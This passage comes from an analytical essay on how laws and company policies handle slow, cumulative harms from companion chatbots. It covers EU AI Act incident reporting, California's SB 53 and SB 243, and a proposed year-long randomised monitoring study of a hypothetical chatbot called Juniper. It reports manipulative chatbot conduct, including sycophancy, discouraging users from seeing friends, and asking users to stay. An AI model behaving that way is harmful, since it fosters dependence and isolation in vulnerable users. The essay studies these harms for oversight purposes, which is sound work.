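The yearly intervals apply to reviews of documents. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its published framework once a year, which it can do without examining any user's history. Anthropic's Risk Reports and the code's model reports are closer to product reviews, but they cover what a model could do if people misused it or lost control of it. A company can write either kind of report without checking how its users have fared over the past six months.

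The reporting deadlines measured in days start only when the developer learns of a harm. Suppose a harm in Juniper takes nine months to form, the developer learns of it five months later, and the developer reports it on the last day Article 73 allows. The report arrives about 441 days after the user's first exposure, and the 15-day limit covers about 3 percent of that time. New York's 72-hour limit would bring the report forward by 12 days.

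In most cases the company reviews itself. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company following the code must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These rules help ensure that somebody has the authority to act on monitoring results, but they don't specify how long a company should observe users.

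### When do the EU's monitoring duties begin?

In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed much of the EU's AI Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers only Chapter III, which contains most of the obligations for high-risk systems. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists both articles as applying from that day to AI in certain regulated products.

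However, both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and an article in Chapter III defines those systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the definition takes effect on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The more convincing reading is that no system is legally high-risk until then, so the monitoring duty does not yet cover any system. The amending law does not state this explicitly, but a provider can hardly monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

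Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. If a system changes slightly every fortnight, no single change might count as significant, even if a year of them together would.

Article 72 requires a written monitoring plan but sets no review interval. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. Providers of systems for sensitive uses will then have three months before their duties start in practice. The guidance could recommend a minimum follow-up period for harms that emerge slowly, but the amended article does not require it to.

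Most companion chatbots will fall outside both articles. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification* lists the eight areas of sensitive use, which include education, employment and law enforcement but not companionship. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that whether a system belongs to one of these areas depends largely on the purpose its provider intends for it. Juniper is intended for companionship, so it could have 100,000 dependent users without being classified as high-risk.

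A chatbot for treating depression could qualify as a medical device and therefore as high-risk under the AI Act. But for medical devices, Article 73 of the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, while the EU's separate device rules govern reports of harm to patients. The chatbot's provider would therefore not have to report a patient's psychosis under the AI Act.

The amending law also gives the AI Office, a department of the Commission, sole authority over most chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. The office can order such a company to keep data it needs to check compliance. This power could matter more for slow harms than a reporting deadline, because nobody can reconstruct nine months of use from logs that a company deletes after 90 days. But it does not require anyone to study users, and the office can use it only to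 check compliance with duties the Act already imposes.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission had begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Does a gradual harm count as an incident?

Suppose Juniper did fall under Article 73. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms, including death and serious harm to health, but it does not define "incident". In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission tries to define the word.

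The draft counts a psychological disease as serious if it keeps someone from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. It also counts any condition that requires a hospital stay. A delusion that puts a user in hospital would qualify, but loneliness or a lapsed friendship would count only if it led to illness. Much of what researchers have measured in chatbot users therefore falls below the threshold.

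It is harder to say what would count as the incident. The draft describes incidents as unplanned deviations in performance, such as a significant drop in accuracy, a temporary outage or unexpected behaviour. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 would fit, because the company had not intended that behaviour. But if Juniper's developer designs it to be warm and possessive, and it behaves as designed for nine months, it has not deviated from anything. The draft also quotes a broader definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm. That definition would suit gradual harm much better, and the Commission says it wants to align with the OECD where possible.

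The Act also offers no other route for a mild harm that affects very many people. It sets a two-day deadline for "widespread infringements", which harm the collective interests of people in several countries. The draft gives public health as an example of such an interest. But the deadline applies only if the infringement is also a serious incident.

The draft's test for causation is a further obstacle. An incident caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or if this is more probable than not. Suppose that over nine months 1,000 of Juniper's users would have become seriously depressed anyway, and that Juniper causes another 600 cases. If nothing distinguishes the two groups, the chance that Juniper caused any particular case is 600/1,600, or 37.5 percent, so no single case meets the test even though Juniper caused 600 of them. Rofecoxib would also narrowly fail the test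 on the APPROVe trial's main result, since a relative risk of 1.92 implies a chance of about 48 percent (1 − 1/1.92) that the drug caused an average case.

The Act may be less demanding than the draft. The European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the law's current wording, requires a report once the provider has established a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link. Juniper's developer would have to report all 1,600 cases if 37.5 percent counts as a reasonable likelihood, and none if it does not. A rule applied case by case is poorly suited to a harm that is visible only in the total.

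After reporting an incident, a provider must investigate it. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates and changes to log files. This protects evidence well when the provider reports a failure within a few days. But if a harm took nine months to emerge, Juniper's developer would have released about 19 newer versions before it had anything to report.

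The code of practice for general-purpose models is better suited to long cases. It requires staged reports on serious harm to mental or physical health, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. After the initial report, the provider must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. It must also keep its documentation for at least five years. No other law or policy in the table comes closer to requiring follow-up, but the updates cover incidents the provider has already recognised, not users who might still be developing a problem.

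### A nine-month harm under two Californian laws

SB 53 and SB 243 took effect on the same day, and a large company that runs a companion chatbot on its own model could be subject to both. Suppose Juniper's developer is such a company. On 1 February 2027, it releases a version of Juniper that discourages users from seeing friends. By 1 November, 60 users have needed hospital treatment for depression or psychosis, and the developer learns of them that week.

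A developer's first duty under SB 53 is to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model (one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power) or a substantially modified one. A fortnightly change of personality may not count as a substantial modification. If it did, the report would have to summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk, but not any effects on friendship.

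On the default schedule, the developer would send the state three summaries between February and November. These describe catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, such as a model escaping control. The annual review of the framework might also fall within those months, but it too concerns catastrophic risk.

In November, the developer must decide whether it has a critical safety incident. Sixty serious injuries would meet SB 53's numerical threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But the injuries must also arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Sixty people who separately became ill over nine months do not meet that definition, so the 15-day deadline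 does not start and the state does not learn about Juniper through this law.

SB 243 applies from the first conversation. The operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If one of the 60 users writes in June that she wants to die, Juniper must direct her to help that day. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on what a user says, so someone who cheerfully describes turning down another invitation will not trigger it.

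The law requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take a break, and to tell them they are talking to an AI, at least every three hours. The three hours are counted within one continuous interaction, so a 15-year-old who talks to Juniper for two hours every evening need never see a reminder, even though the harm builds up over nine months and about 546 hours of conversation.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous calendar year. The 2028 report would therefore include referrals from February to November 2027. If the developer files it on 1 July, the state will see the number 17 months after the harmful version appeared and eight months after the developer learned of the hospital cases. The law does not require operators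 to count users who became isolated or delusional, or to report referrals separately for each version. As with complaints, a larger total might only mean that Juniper had more users.

SB 243 also lets people sue if a violation has injured them. A lawsuit can reveal messages and internal documents that an annual count would not contain, but it usually begins after the harm, and the plaintiff would need to show a violation as well as a decline. If Juniper had a suitable protocol and made every required referral, its developer might have complied with SB 243 throughout the nine months.

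The company policies would add little. A harm like Juniper's falls outside the catastrophic risks that Anthropic's Risk Reports cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025. That October, it promised to add emotional reliance to its standard pre-launch tests, but those tests are separate from the framework's rules on severe harm.

### Why 15 days, or six months?

The European Commission says incident reporting is meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. Its draft guidance adds that reports should help authorities identify harmful patterns early. These are good reasons for a company to report promptly, but they would support a limit of 10 or 20 days just as well as the 15-day limit.

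The AI Act's main deadlines for reporting serious incidents, 15, ten and two days, match those in the EU's rules on medical devices, and the Commission took much of its list of serious health harms from guidance on those devices. Borrowing them was sensible because authorities and manufacturers already knew how to use them. The deadlines suit a faulty insulin pump, because its failure can usually be linked to a specific date and patient. They are not based on how long a chatbot takes to affect someone, which nobody knew when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

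The Commission also has a reason to keep the definitions narrow. In discussing fundamental rights, the draft guidance warns that authorities could otherwise receive many reports that require no action. The concern is reasonable, but a threshold that excludes trivial cases also excludes the mild, early signs of a slow harm, because each looks trivial on its own.

Developers have said less about their intervals. In the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic planned to reassess its models after six months' worth of improvements in how people train and use them. It said it counted calendar time because it had no better way to measure those improvements. Anthropic based this reasoning on how fast models gain dangerous capabilities and did not consider how long a user takes to become dependent.

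Some official guidance calls for continuous monitoring without setting a review interval. *Monitor*, part of an Australian government standard, calls for continuous performance evaluation, anomaly detection and prompt responses to incidents, because a system can degrade as its surroundings and inputs change. Developers still have to decide which users to follow and for how long.

### What NIST learned from the people who do the monitoring

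The 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains the most direct discussion of how often to monitor. They held their three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside experts and a larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. The report gives more than 250 participants, but the attendance figures in its appendix total 216. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements, along with extracts from the 87 papers, by subject and by the type of difficulty they described.

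This method can show what practitioners worry about, but not how common a problem is or which solution works. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The literature search stopped in June 2025, before the lawsuits over GPT-4o and most of the trials of chatbots' psychological effects. Practitioners in a similar exercise today would probably talk more about delusions and dependence.

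Even so, the participants said a lot about how people and AI systems affect each other, which the report calls human factors. The report lists six difficulties under this heading, more than under any of the other five headings. Human factors also made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

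Several of these difficulties are relevant to slow harms. Participants asked how to document changes in users' behaviour over time, and how to monitor sycophancy and human-like design. They wanted to know more about who was using a system without collecting identifying information, since the stakes are different for a child and a doctor. They also thought developers made too little use of their existing data on how people use their products.

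The report places the overhead of long-term tracking under a different heading, functionality, which covers whether a system still works as intended. That heading suits a model whose accuracy falls over time, but Juniper could work as intended while its users lost touch with their friends. If a company gave long-term tracking to its engineers and human factors to its user researchers, it could have nobody following users over the long term. The report does recognise the wider problem, citing a paper that says long-term tracking of AI agents may be necessary to find "delayed and diffuse impacts".

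Participants also described obstacles inside organisations. One said that clearance for a study involving people can take months, even when the study is exempt from full ethical review. At that pace, a team that releases every two weeks might release six versions before it could question its first user. Others mentioned the cost of monitoring, the lack of incentives to report incidents, and the need for agreed thresholds for triggering a review or correction.

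Section 3.3.3 of the report, "Cadence – When to Monitor?", is two short paragraphs, almost entirely questions. Participants asked what the right cadence was and whether "continuous" monitoring meant continuous. They also asked whether timing should depend on the calendar, on events or on both, and how to think about monitoring over the long term instead of one incident at a time. The section recommends no interval and cites no study comparing intervals.

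In a paper, Berglund asks whether developers should stop re-evaluating a model once they have withdrawn it or once more powerful models are in use. By February 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT and had more powerful models in use. Someone who became dependent on GPT-4o that winter might not have told a doctor until the summer, when OpenAI's safety reviewers had newer models to examine.

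## How can a review programme be designed for slow harms?

Laws and standards leave the length of follow-up to the developer, so a team that wants to find slow harms has to design its own programme. It must make most design choices before a change goes live, because it can't run a baseline survey of users afterwards.

Suppose Juniper has a million users and its developer plans to give it a more powerful memory. Juniper now remembers only the facts users ask it to save. With the new feature, it would draw on everything they have ever told it.

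### Naming the harm and guessing its latency

The team first writes down the harm it fears as a prediction that could prove wrong. For example, it might predict that, a year after launch, isolation will be more common among users with the memory feature than among users without it. "Memory may affect wellbeing" would be too vague to test. The team counts people as isolated if they have not spoken to a friend or relative, in person or by phone, for two weeks. Suppose 5 percent of users meet this definition before launch.

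A chatbot's memory of past conversations may contribute to slow harms. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tailored to you* that participants in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial were more likely to see a chatbot as a friend, and AI as conscious, if the chatbot could consult earlier conversations. Memory had no measurable effect on participants' social or emotional health, but four weeks may have been too short to detect one.

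The team also has to guess how long the harm takes to appear. If the chance of onset is constant, as before, 86 percent of cases begin within the first year when the average delay is six months, but only 49 percent do when it is 18 months. The team should therefore publish its guess with its results. An early first survey is still worthwhile, because *How AI Companionship Develops* found that people can quickly come to treat even a generic chatbot as a companion. Each survey should also ask an open question about what has changed in the person's life, in case the team is looking for the wrong harm.

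### Choosing signals

The programme needs at least one signal from the model's replies and one from users' lives. Mitchell and colleagues note that long simulations tend to drift into unrealistic scenarios, so simulated users cannot replace real ones here.

For the model, the team could adapt the method in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft. Instead of harm itself, the researchers look for eight behaviours that a reader can recognise in a single reply, such as claiming emotions, presenting the chatbot as better than human company, or asking the user to stay because the chatbot would be lonely. They fixed the definitions before building any detectors, so they could not adjust the definitions to suit the results.

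Their best detector has two stages. A classifier that uses little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then checks them. In a test against human labels, 86 percent of its flags were correct and it found 76 percent of the examples, averaged across the eight behaviours. In a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, it flagged 1.5 percent of replies, and the first stage cut the language model's work by 97 percent.

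If Juniper sent 50 million replies a week and 1.5 percent were flagged, the team would have 750,000 flags a week, too many to read. It should instead base its alerts on the flag rate for each release and on repeated flags for the same person. Akpinar and colleagues found that in conversations from people who had experienced delusions, a behaviour that had just occurred was about four to seven times as likely as usual to occur again in the next reply.

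The team would first have to check the detector on its own product. When Akpinar and colleagues tested excerpts from Replika, a companion chatbot, a language model working alone flagged 27 percent of replies for claiming a physical body. Many of these replies contained role-play, such as a stage direction about taking the user's hand, and it is unclear whether role-play should count. The researchers also stress that a flag is not evidence of harm, and that linking flags to people's later wellbeing requires a separate study. Juniper's team could run that study by collecting flags and wellbeing data from the same users.

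### A fixed baseline and a comparison group

Before launch, the team saves a set of test conversations, the current detector, the exact wording of the survey, and a working copy of Juniper with its instructions and memory settings. It saves the instructions and settings because instructions and memory defaults can change what a model does across sessions even if the model itself stays the same (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*).

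Next, the team invites users to join a year-long study and randomly divides 20,000 volunteers into two groups. Only one group gets the new memory, but both get all the other releases, so after a year they differ in one feature instead of 26 versions. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, varying one memory practice while keeping everything else similar.

The team can borrow some details from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), which reports a randomised experiment on giving up AI assistants. The researchers grouped participants by how heavily they used ChatGPT and how long they had had an account, then randomised within those groups to split heavy users and newcomers evenly. They also used a browser extension to block 36 AI services and check compliance. Juniper's developer should not block its competitors, but it should ask whether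 people in the held-back group have started using another chatbot with a long memory. If many have, the study will underestimate the feature's effect.

Without a comparison group, the team could easily attribute the effects of ordinary use to the chatbot's memory. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier sessions or had information from a survey, and others had neither. Users' sense of closeness to the chatbot and their views of its competence changed mainly because of repeated use, not personalisation.

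The start of a user's exposure is hard to define because it can come long after launch. Over six months, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues studied 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support (*Engagement-Optimized Care*, 2026). Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal conversations without noticing. One recalled wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Each survey should therefore ask what people now use Juniper for. Someone who joined in March to practise Spanish may have had no relevant exposure until August.

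### Consent, fairness and privacy

Companies routinely run A/B tests without asking each user, but this study is looking for a serious harm, so participants should be told. The invitation would explain that the developer does not know whether long memory leads to isolation and that a random draw decides who gets the feature. Volunteers may differ from other users, which would make the result less representative, but the comparison between the two groups remains fair because the team randomises only after people agree.

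The study may seem unfair to one group or the other, depending on whether memory turns out to be helpful or harmful, but it is defensible while the team does not know which. Both groups must still receive every safety fix, and anyone must be able to leave without losing access to Juniper. Deciding whether to admit people with a history of psychosis is harder. Excluding them protects them from the study but not from the product, and the team has the most reason to worry about these people and would know less about them than about anyone else.

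Privacy is a strong objection to any long record. According to *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), which used chat histories donated with consent, a long history may still identify someone after researchers remove names and similar details. Li and colleagues warn that a safety measure can create a new risk if it requires a psychological profile of every user.

Juniper's team could limit this risk by storing no conversation text from the 20,000 volunteers, only their survey answers and weekly counts of flagged replies. The team would then be unable to check in December what Juniper wrote in February, so a few hundred volunteers could separately agree to donate their conversations. Akbulut and colleagues let participants ask for permanent removal of their data at the end of their study, and Juniper's users should have the same right. If people who had a bad year are more likely to use it, the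 results will look too favourable, so the team should at least report how many people in each group asked for removal.

### Setting the limits before the results arrive

If all 10,000 people in each group answered the final survey, the team would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in isolation from 5 percent to about 5.9 percent, at the 5 percent significance level. If only 4,000 in each group answered, isolation would have to rise to about 6.45 percent for the same chance of detection. Reminders, short questionnaires and payment therefore help the study detect small rises as much as inviting more people at the start would.

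The developer also has to decide how much harm it would accept. Among a million users, a rise of one percentage point means 10,000 more isolated people. Suppose the developer agrees to keep the feature only if the study rules out a rise of one point or more. With 4,000 people left in each group, the margin of error is about one point, so a harmless feature would have only a slightly better than even chance of passing, compared with about 90 percent if nobody dropped out. A harmless feature would almost certainly pass a two-point limit even with 4,000 people per group, but the developer would then be accepting the possibility of nearly 20,000 more isolated people. It should set the limit in writing before anyone has seen a result or become attached to the feature.

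The team plans to survey people after one, three, six and 12 months. To limit false alarms, it will withdraw the feature at one of the first three reviews only if the p-value is below 0.001, and at the last review only if it is below the usual 0.05. Li and colleagues argue that more restrictive measures need stronger evidence, and that developers can test reversible safeguards while the evidence develops. The team therefore adds a rule that if the p-value falls below 0.01 at an early review, the developer will switch memory off by default for new users, who can still turn it on.

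The following table assumes that memory will eventually isolate an additional 3 percent of users, after an average of six months. It also assumes that nobody recovers during the year and that isolated people are no more likely than others to leave the study.

| Review | People left in each group | Rise needed for an 80 percent chance of detection | Actual rise by then | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
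| One month | 8,000 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 2% |
| Three months | 6,500 | 1.7 points | 1.2 points | 36% |
| Six months | 5,000 | 2.0 points | 1.9 points | 76% |
| Twelve months | 4,000 | 1.45 points | 2.6 points | More than 99% |

### Triggered reviews and the authority to act

Some events should start a review before the next survey. For Juniper, these might include a doubling in the rate of flagged replies, two similar reports from relatives within a month, a change to the chatbot's personality, or a plan to admit teenagers. An outside study that finds harm from a similar feature should also count. The developer's decision to retire a model should start a review too, so that somebody saves the baseline and the means of contacting users before engineers delete them.

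A review does little good if the people running it can only make recommendations. Juniper's developer gives one named safety lead the power to switch off memory within a day. The safety lead does not report to the head of product. The chief executive can reverse the decision, but only in writing and with reasons that outside reviewers will read. The plan also needs a default for when people disagree or a survey runs late. If a cohort review is missed, the developer may not extend memory to any new group of users, since otherwise it could keep expanding the feature while reviews were delayed.

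### Juniper's year

The developer launches memory in January for everyone except the 10,000 people in the held-back group.

| Review | Evidence | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous alarms | Broken crisis links, signs of immediate danger, sudden changes in flagged replies | Stop or reverse a release within hours |
| Fortnightly triage | Alarms, complaints, letters from relatives, results on the fixed test conversations | Repair a fault, delay a release or call a triggered review |
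| One month | First follow-up survey, dropout and contamination | Repair the study, or withdraw memory if the effect is very large |
| Three months | Second survey, interviews with people who left | Switch memory off by default for new users, or withdraw it |
| Six months | Third survey, link between flagged replies and isolation | Continue, redesign or withdraw the feature |
| Twelve months | Final survey of both groups | Keep, change or withdraw the feature, or extend the study |
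| Annual outside review | The original plan, the data and every decision | Reject the team's conclusion, change the limits or add new harms |

In the third week, an alarm shows that Juniper has begun asking three times as many users to stay when they say goodbye. The team traces this to a new release and reverses it that afternoon. The team doesn't need to prove harm first, because nobody wanted the behaviour and removing it has little downside.

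At the February review, the team finds isolation at 5.5 percent among people with the memory feature and 5 percent among those without it. Chance could easily explain the difference, so the team uses the meeting to check the study itself. It discovers that people with the feature are dropping out slightly faster and starts phoning a random sample of those who left.

In March, the team receives letters from two families at its fortnightly triage, each describing someone who has stopped answering calls. The team calls a triggered review, which finds no fault in any single reply. At the fortnightly triage, the team could have recorded that it had seen no proof of a slow harm, but the plan does not allow it to declare the feature safe there.

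By April, isolation is at 6.2 percent with memory and 5 percent without. The p-value is about 0.003, which is low enough to switch the feature off by default for new users but not to withdraw it. In July, the figures are 6.9 and 5 percent, the p-value is well below 0.001, and the developer withdraws the feature.

The study continues after that, because it can now compare people who had the feature for six months with people who never had it. If the gap between the two groups has closed by January, the isolation was at least partly reversible. If it hasn't, switching the feature off was not enough, and the developer has to consider what else it owes the people who had it.

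### Would it have been better to wait?

The programme worked in this example, but by July the memory feature had isolated about 18,600 of the 980,000 users outside the study. If the developer had first given the feature only to the 10,000 volunteers, it would have isolated about 190 people. But everyone else would have waited six months for a feature that many would have enjoyed and some would have found useful.

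Critics of long studies object to this delay and to the expense. Li and colleagues reply that the amount of evidence should depend on what the product is for. A tool that does one isolated task does not need the same evaluation as a persistent personal adviser. By that reasoning, Juniper's developer should delay a change in how the chatbot remembers or befriends people, but not a new font or a faster voice. The developer could not run a year-long holdback for each of its 26 annual releases anyway, because the groups would overlap and volunteers would tire of surveys.

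The surveys would be fairly cheap. With the dropout shown above, the team would collect 67,000 responses in the year, including the first survey before launch. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants 20 dollars an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute survey would cost about 3.33 dollars and the whole set about 223,000 dollars, or 22 cents per Juniper user. Staff would cost extra, and a small start-up might not be able to afford the total. But a company that can't afford to follow 20,000 people could offer long memory to fewer users or not offer it at all.

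### When users need what the developer should withdraw

Withdrawing memory in July would make Juniper forget most of what its users had told it. Some would feel they had lost a confidant, as the reaction to GPT-4o's retirement suggests. Vecchione and colleagues describe model updates that disrupted established relationships between users and chatbots. They also argue that people often keep using chatbots despite worrying about dependence because they lack other support. Several participants had stopped therapy because of the cost, so telling someone in that position to see a therapist instead would not help.

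The launch plan should therefore include how to withdraw the feature. The developer could warn users that the feature is experimental, let them keep a copy of what Juniper remembers, and reduce Juniper's memory over several weeks while offering access to human support. If there is time, it could first remove memory from a random 1,000 users and see how they fare. It should not wait that long if Juniper is encouraging people to stop medication or harm themselves.

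Participants in the experiment on giving up AI assistants became less lonely and more sociable, which is some reassurance. But they had volunteered to stop and had mainly been using ChatGPT, so they weren't grieving for a companion. Vecchione and colleagues' group was small and also self-selected, so it can't show how common distress would be. Users' attachment is a reason to plan a chatbot's withdrawal carefully, but if it became a reason never to withdraw one, the chatbots that fostered the most dependence would be the hardest to remove.

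The final results may arrive after the developer has replaced Juniper's underlying model. They are still useful if the next model has the same kind of memory, and they show which early signals predicted isolation. They may also matter to people who need treatment or compensation. The developer should keep the old version, the study data and a reporting address for at least the assumed latency plus the reporting delay. Morrin and colleagues want future surveillance to relate harms to model deployments and updates, which requires recording the model version with each report. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests adapting the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected drug reactions. A public scheme like that would continue even if the model were retired and the company closed.

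### Publishing results and paying the reviewers

The developer should publish its plan before launch and its results on a fixed date, whatever they are. Li and colleagues want companies to state which outputs, patterns of use, groups of people and product settings they have tested, and how long they followed users. Juniper's statement could be as short as "We followed 20,000 adult volunteers for 12 months, and 8,000 completed the study. We did not study teenagers." A parent would learn more from that than from a claim that Juniper has passed rigorous safety tests.

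A team that depends on Juniper's success may interpret an ambiguous result in its favour, even if everyone is honest. Outside reviewers can help, but they may be biased too if the developer chooses and pays them. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, cite a study of post-approval drug research to show that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without suitable incentives. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, recommend rotating evaluators, protecting whistleblowers and prohibiting conflicts of interest. The developer could pay into a fund that appoints the reviewers, so that it could not dismiss them for an unwelcome conclusion. The reviewers would also need access to the data, because they could verify little from the developer's slides alone.

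### Four published proposals

Li and colleagues propose that evidence of sustained use should become part of deployment decisions for products that offer recurring personal advice or companionship. This would have forced Juniper's developer to discuss slow harms before January, but not necessarily to run a study first. They ask for evidence proportionate to the product's role but set no minimum length or sample size, so a company could comply with a three-week trial if it was open about the limits. The proposal is still the easiest of the four to adopt now, because a developer can disclose how long it has followed its users without waiting for a new institution.

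Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, focus on what happens after a review finds a problem. They compare a psychological support chatbot with a therapist, who has a code of ethics, professional training and regular supervision. The developer would have to state the chatbot's values, show how training instils them, and monitor its users across sessions. If monitoring showed that users were growing dependent on the chatbot, the developer would have to revise the values or the training instead of only filtering the worst replies.

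Williams and colleagues want regulators to ask whether these three parts together make safety plausible, much as regulators ask for a plausible biological explanation of how a treatment works. But plausible explanations can be wrong, as they were for the heart-rhythm drugs that increased deaths. Williams and colleagues also require evidence from before and after deployment, but they leave the choice of measures largely to the developer. Regulators could set minimum expectations, which for a product like Juniper should include measuring an outcome in users' lives.

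Williams and Scurrell would organise monitoring by age. They divide life into six stages and propose five characteristics that affect how a chatbot's behaviour leads to injury, such as a person's ability to stop using it or the risk that it will replace human company. They would use simulated users to look for problems, have experts investigate them, and continuously compare each age group with its own baseline. An evaluator could then calculate the share of age and risk combinations that had a test, a baseline and a limit that triggers action.

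Dividing the study by age could reveal harm that an average hides. If isolation rose sharply among people over 65 but not among others, Juniper's overall figure might hardly change. But dividing the study also makes each group smaller. If 5 percent of the volunteers were over 65, there would be 500 in each arm, and even without dropout the smallest rise the team could reliably detect would be from 5 to about 9.6 percent. To detect smaller rises, the team would have to recruit older people well beyond their share of users.

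The proposed stages are also only a hypothesis about where the risks are greatest. Williams and Scurrell list the replacement of human company as a heightened risk for children over seven, teenagers and people over 65, but not for adults between 18 and 64. If Juniper's team monitored only the heightened risks, it would not look for isolation among most of its working-age users. Williams and Scurrell also acknowledge that a difference between age groups may reflect people's generation rather than their age.

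Stein and colleagues want governments to combine data on where companies use AI, how people use it and what harm follows, then link the findings to specific safeguards. Different organisations now hold this data separately. Juniper's team cannot see what happens to someone who deletes the app, moves to a competitor and is admitted to hospital in the autumn. A public body could in principle connect those events, and notice if five companion chatbots each had an effect too small for its own developer to detect.

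The proposal also carries the greatest privacy risk of the four. Stein and colleagues suggest asking for consent, anonymising conversations and collecting only totals where those are enough, as when the UK's Office for National Statistics receives combined data from payment companies. Totals would be enough to track how many people use companion chatbots, but not to link one person's chatbot use to a later hospital visit. For that, a government would need either consent from a large cohort or a secure way to link records without revealing them to the company.

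Companies might share such data voluntarily, but Stein and colleagues expect those that do to be unrepresentative. Mandatory reporting would reach the others, but if a government requires statistics on misuse, a company may have an incentive to detect less of it. The same could happen with isolation, since a developer that never surveys its users has nothing to report. A government that wanted comparable figures would therefore have to specify the survey, the cohort and the length of follow-up.
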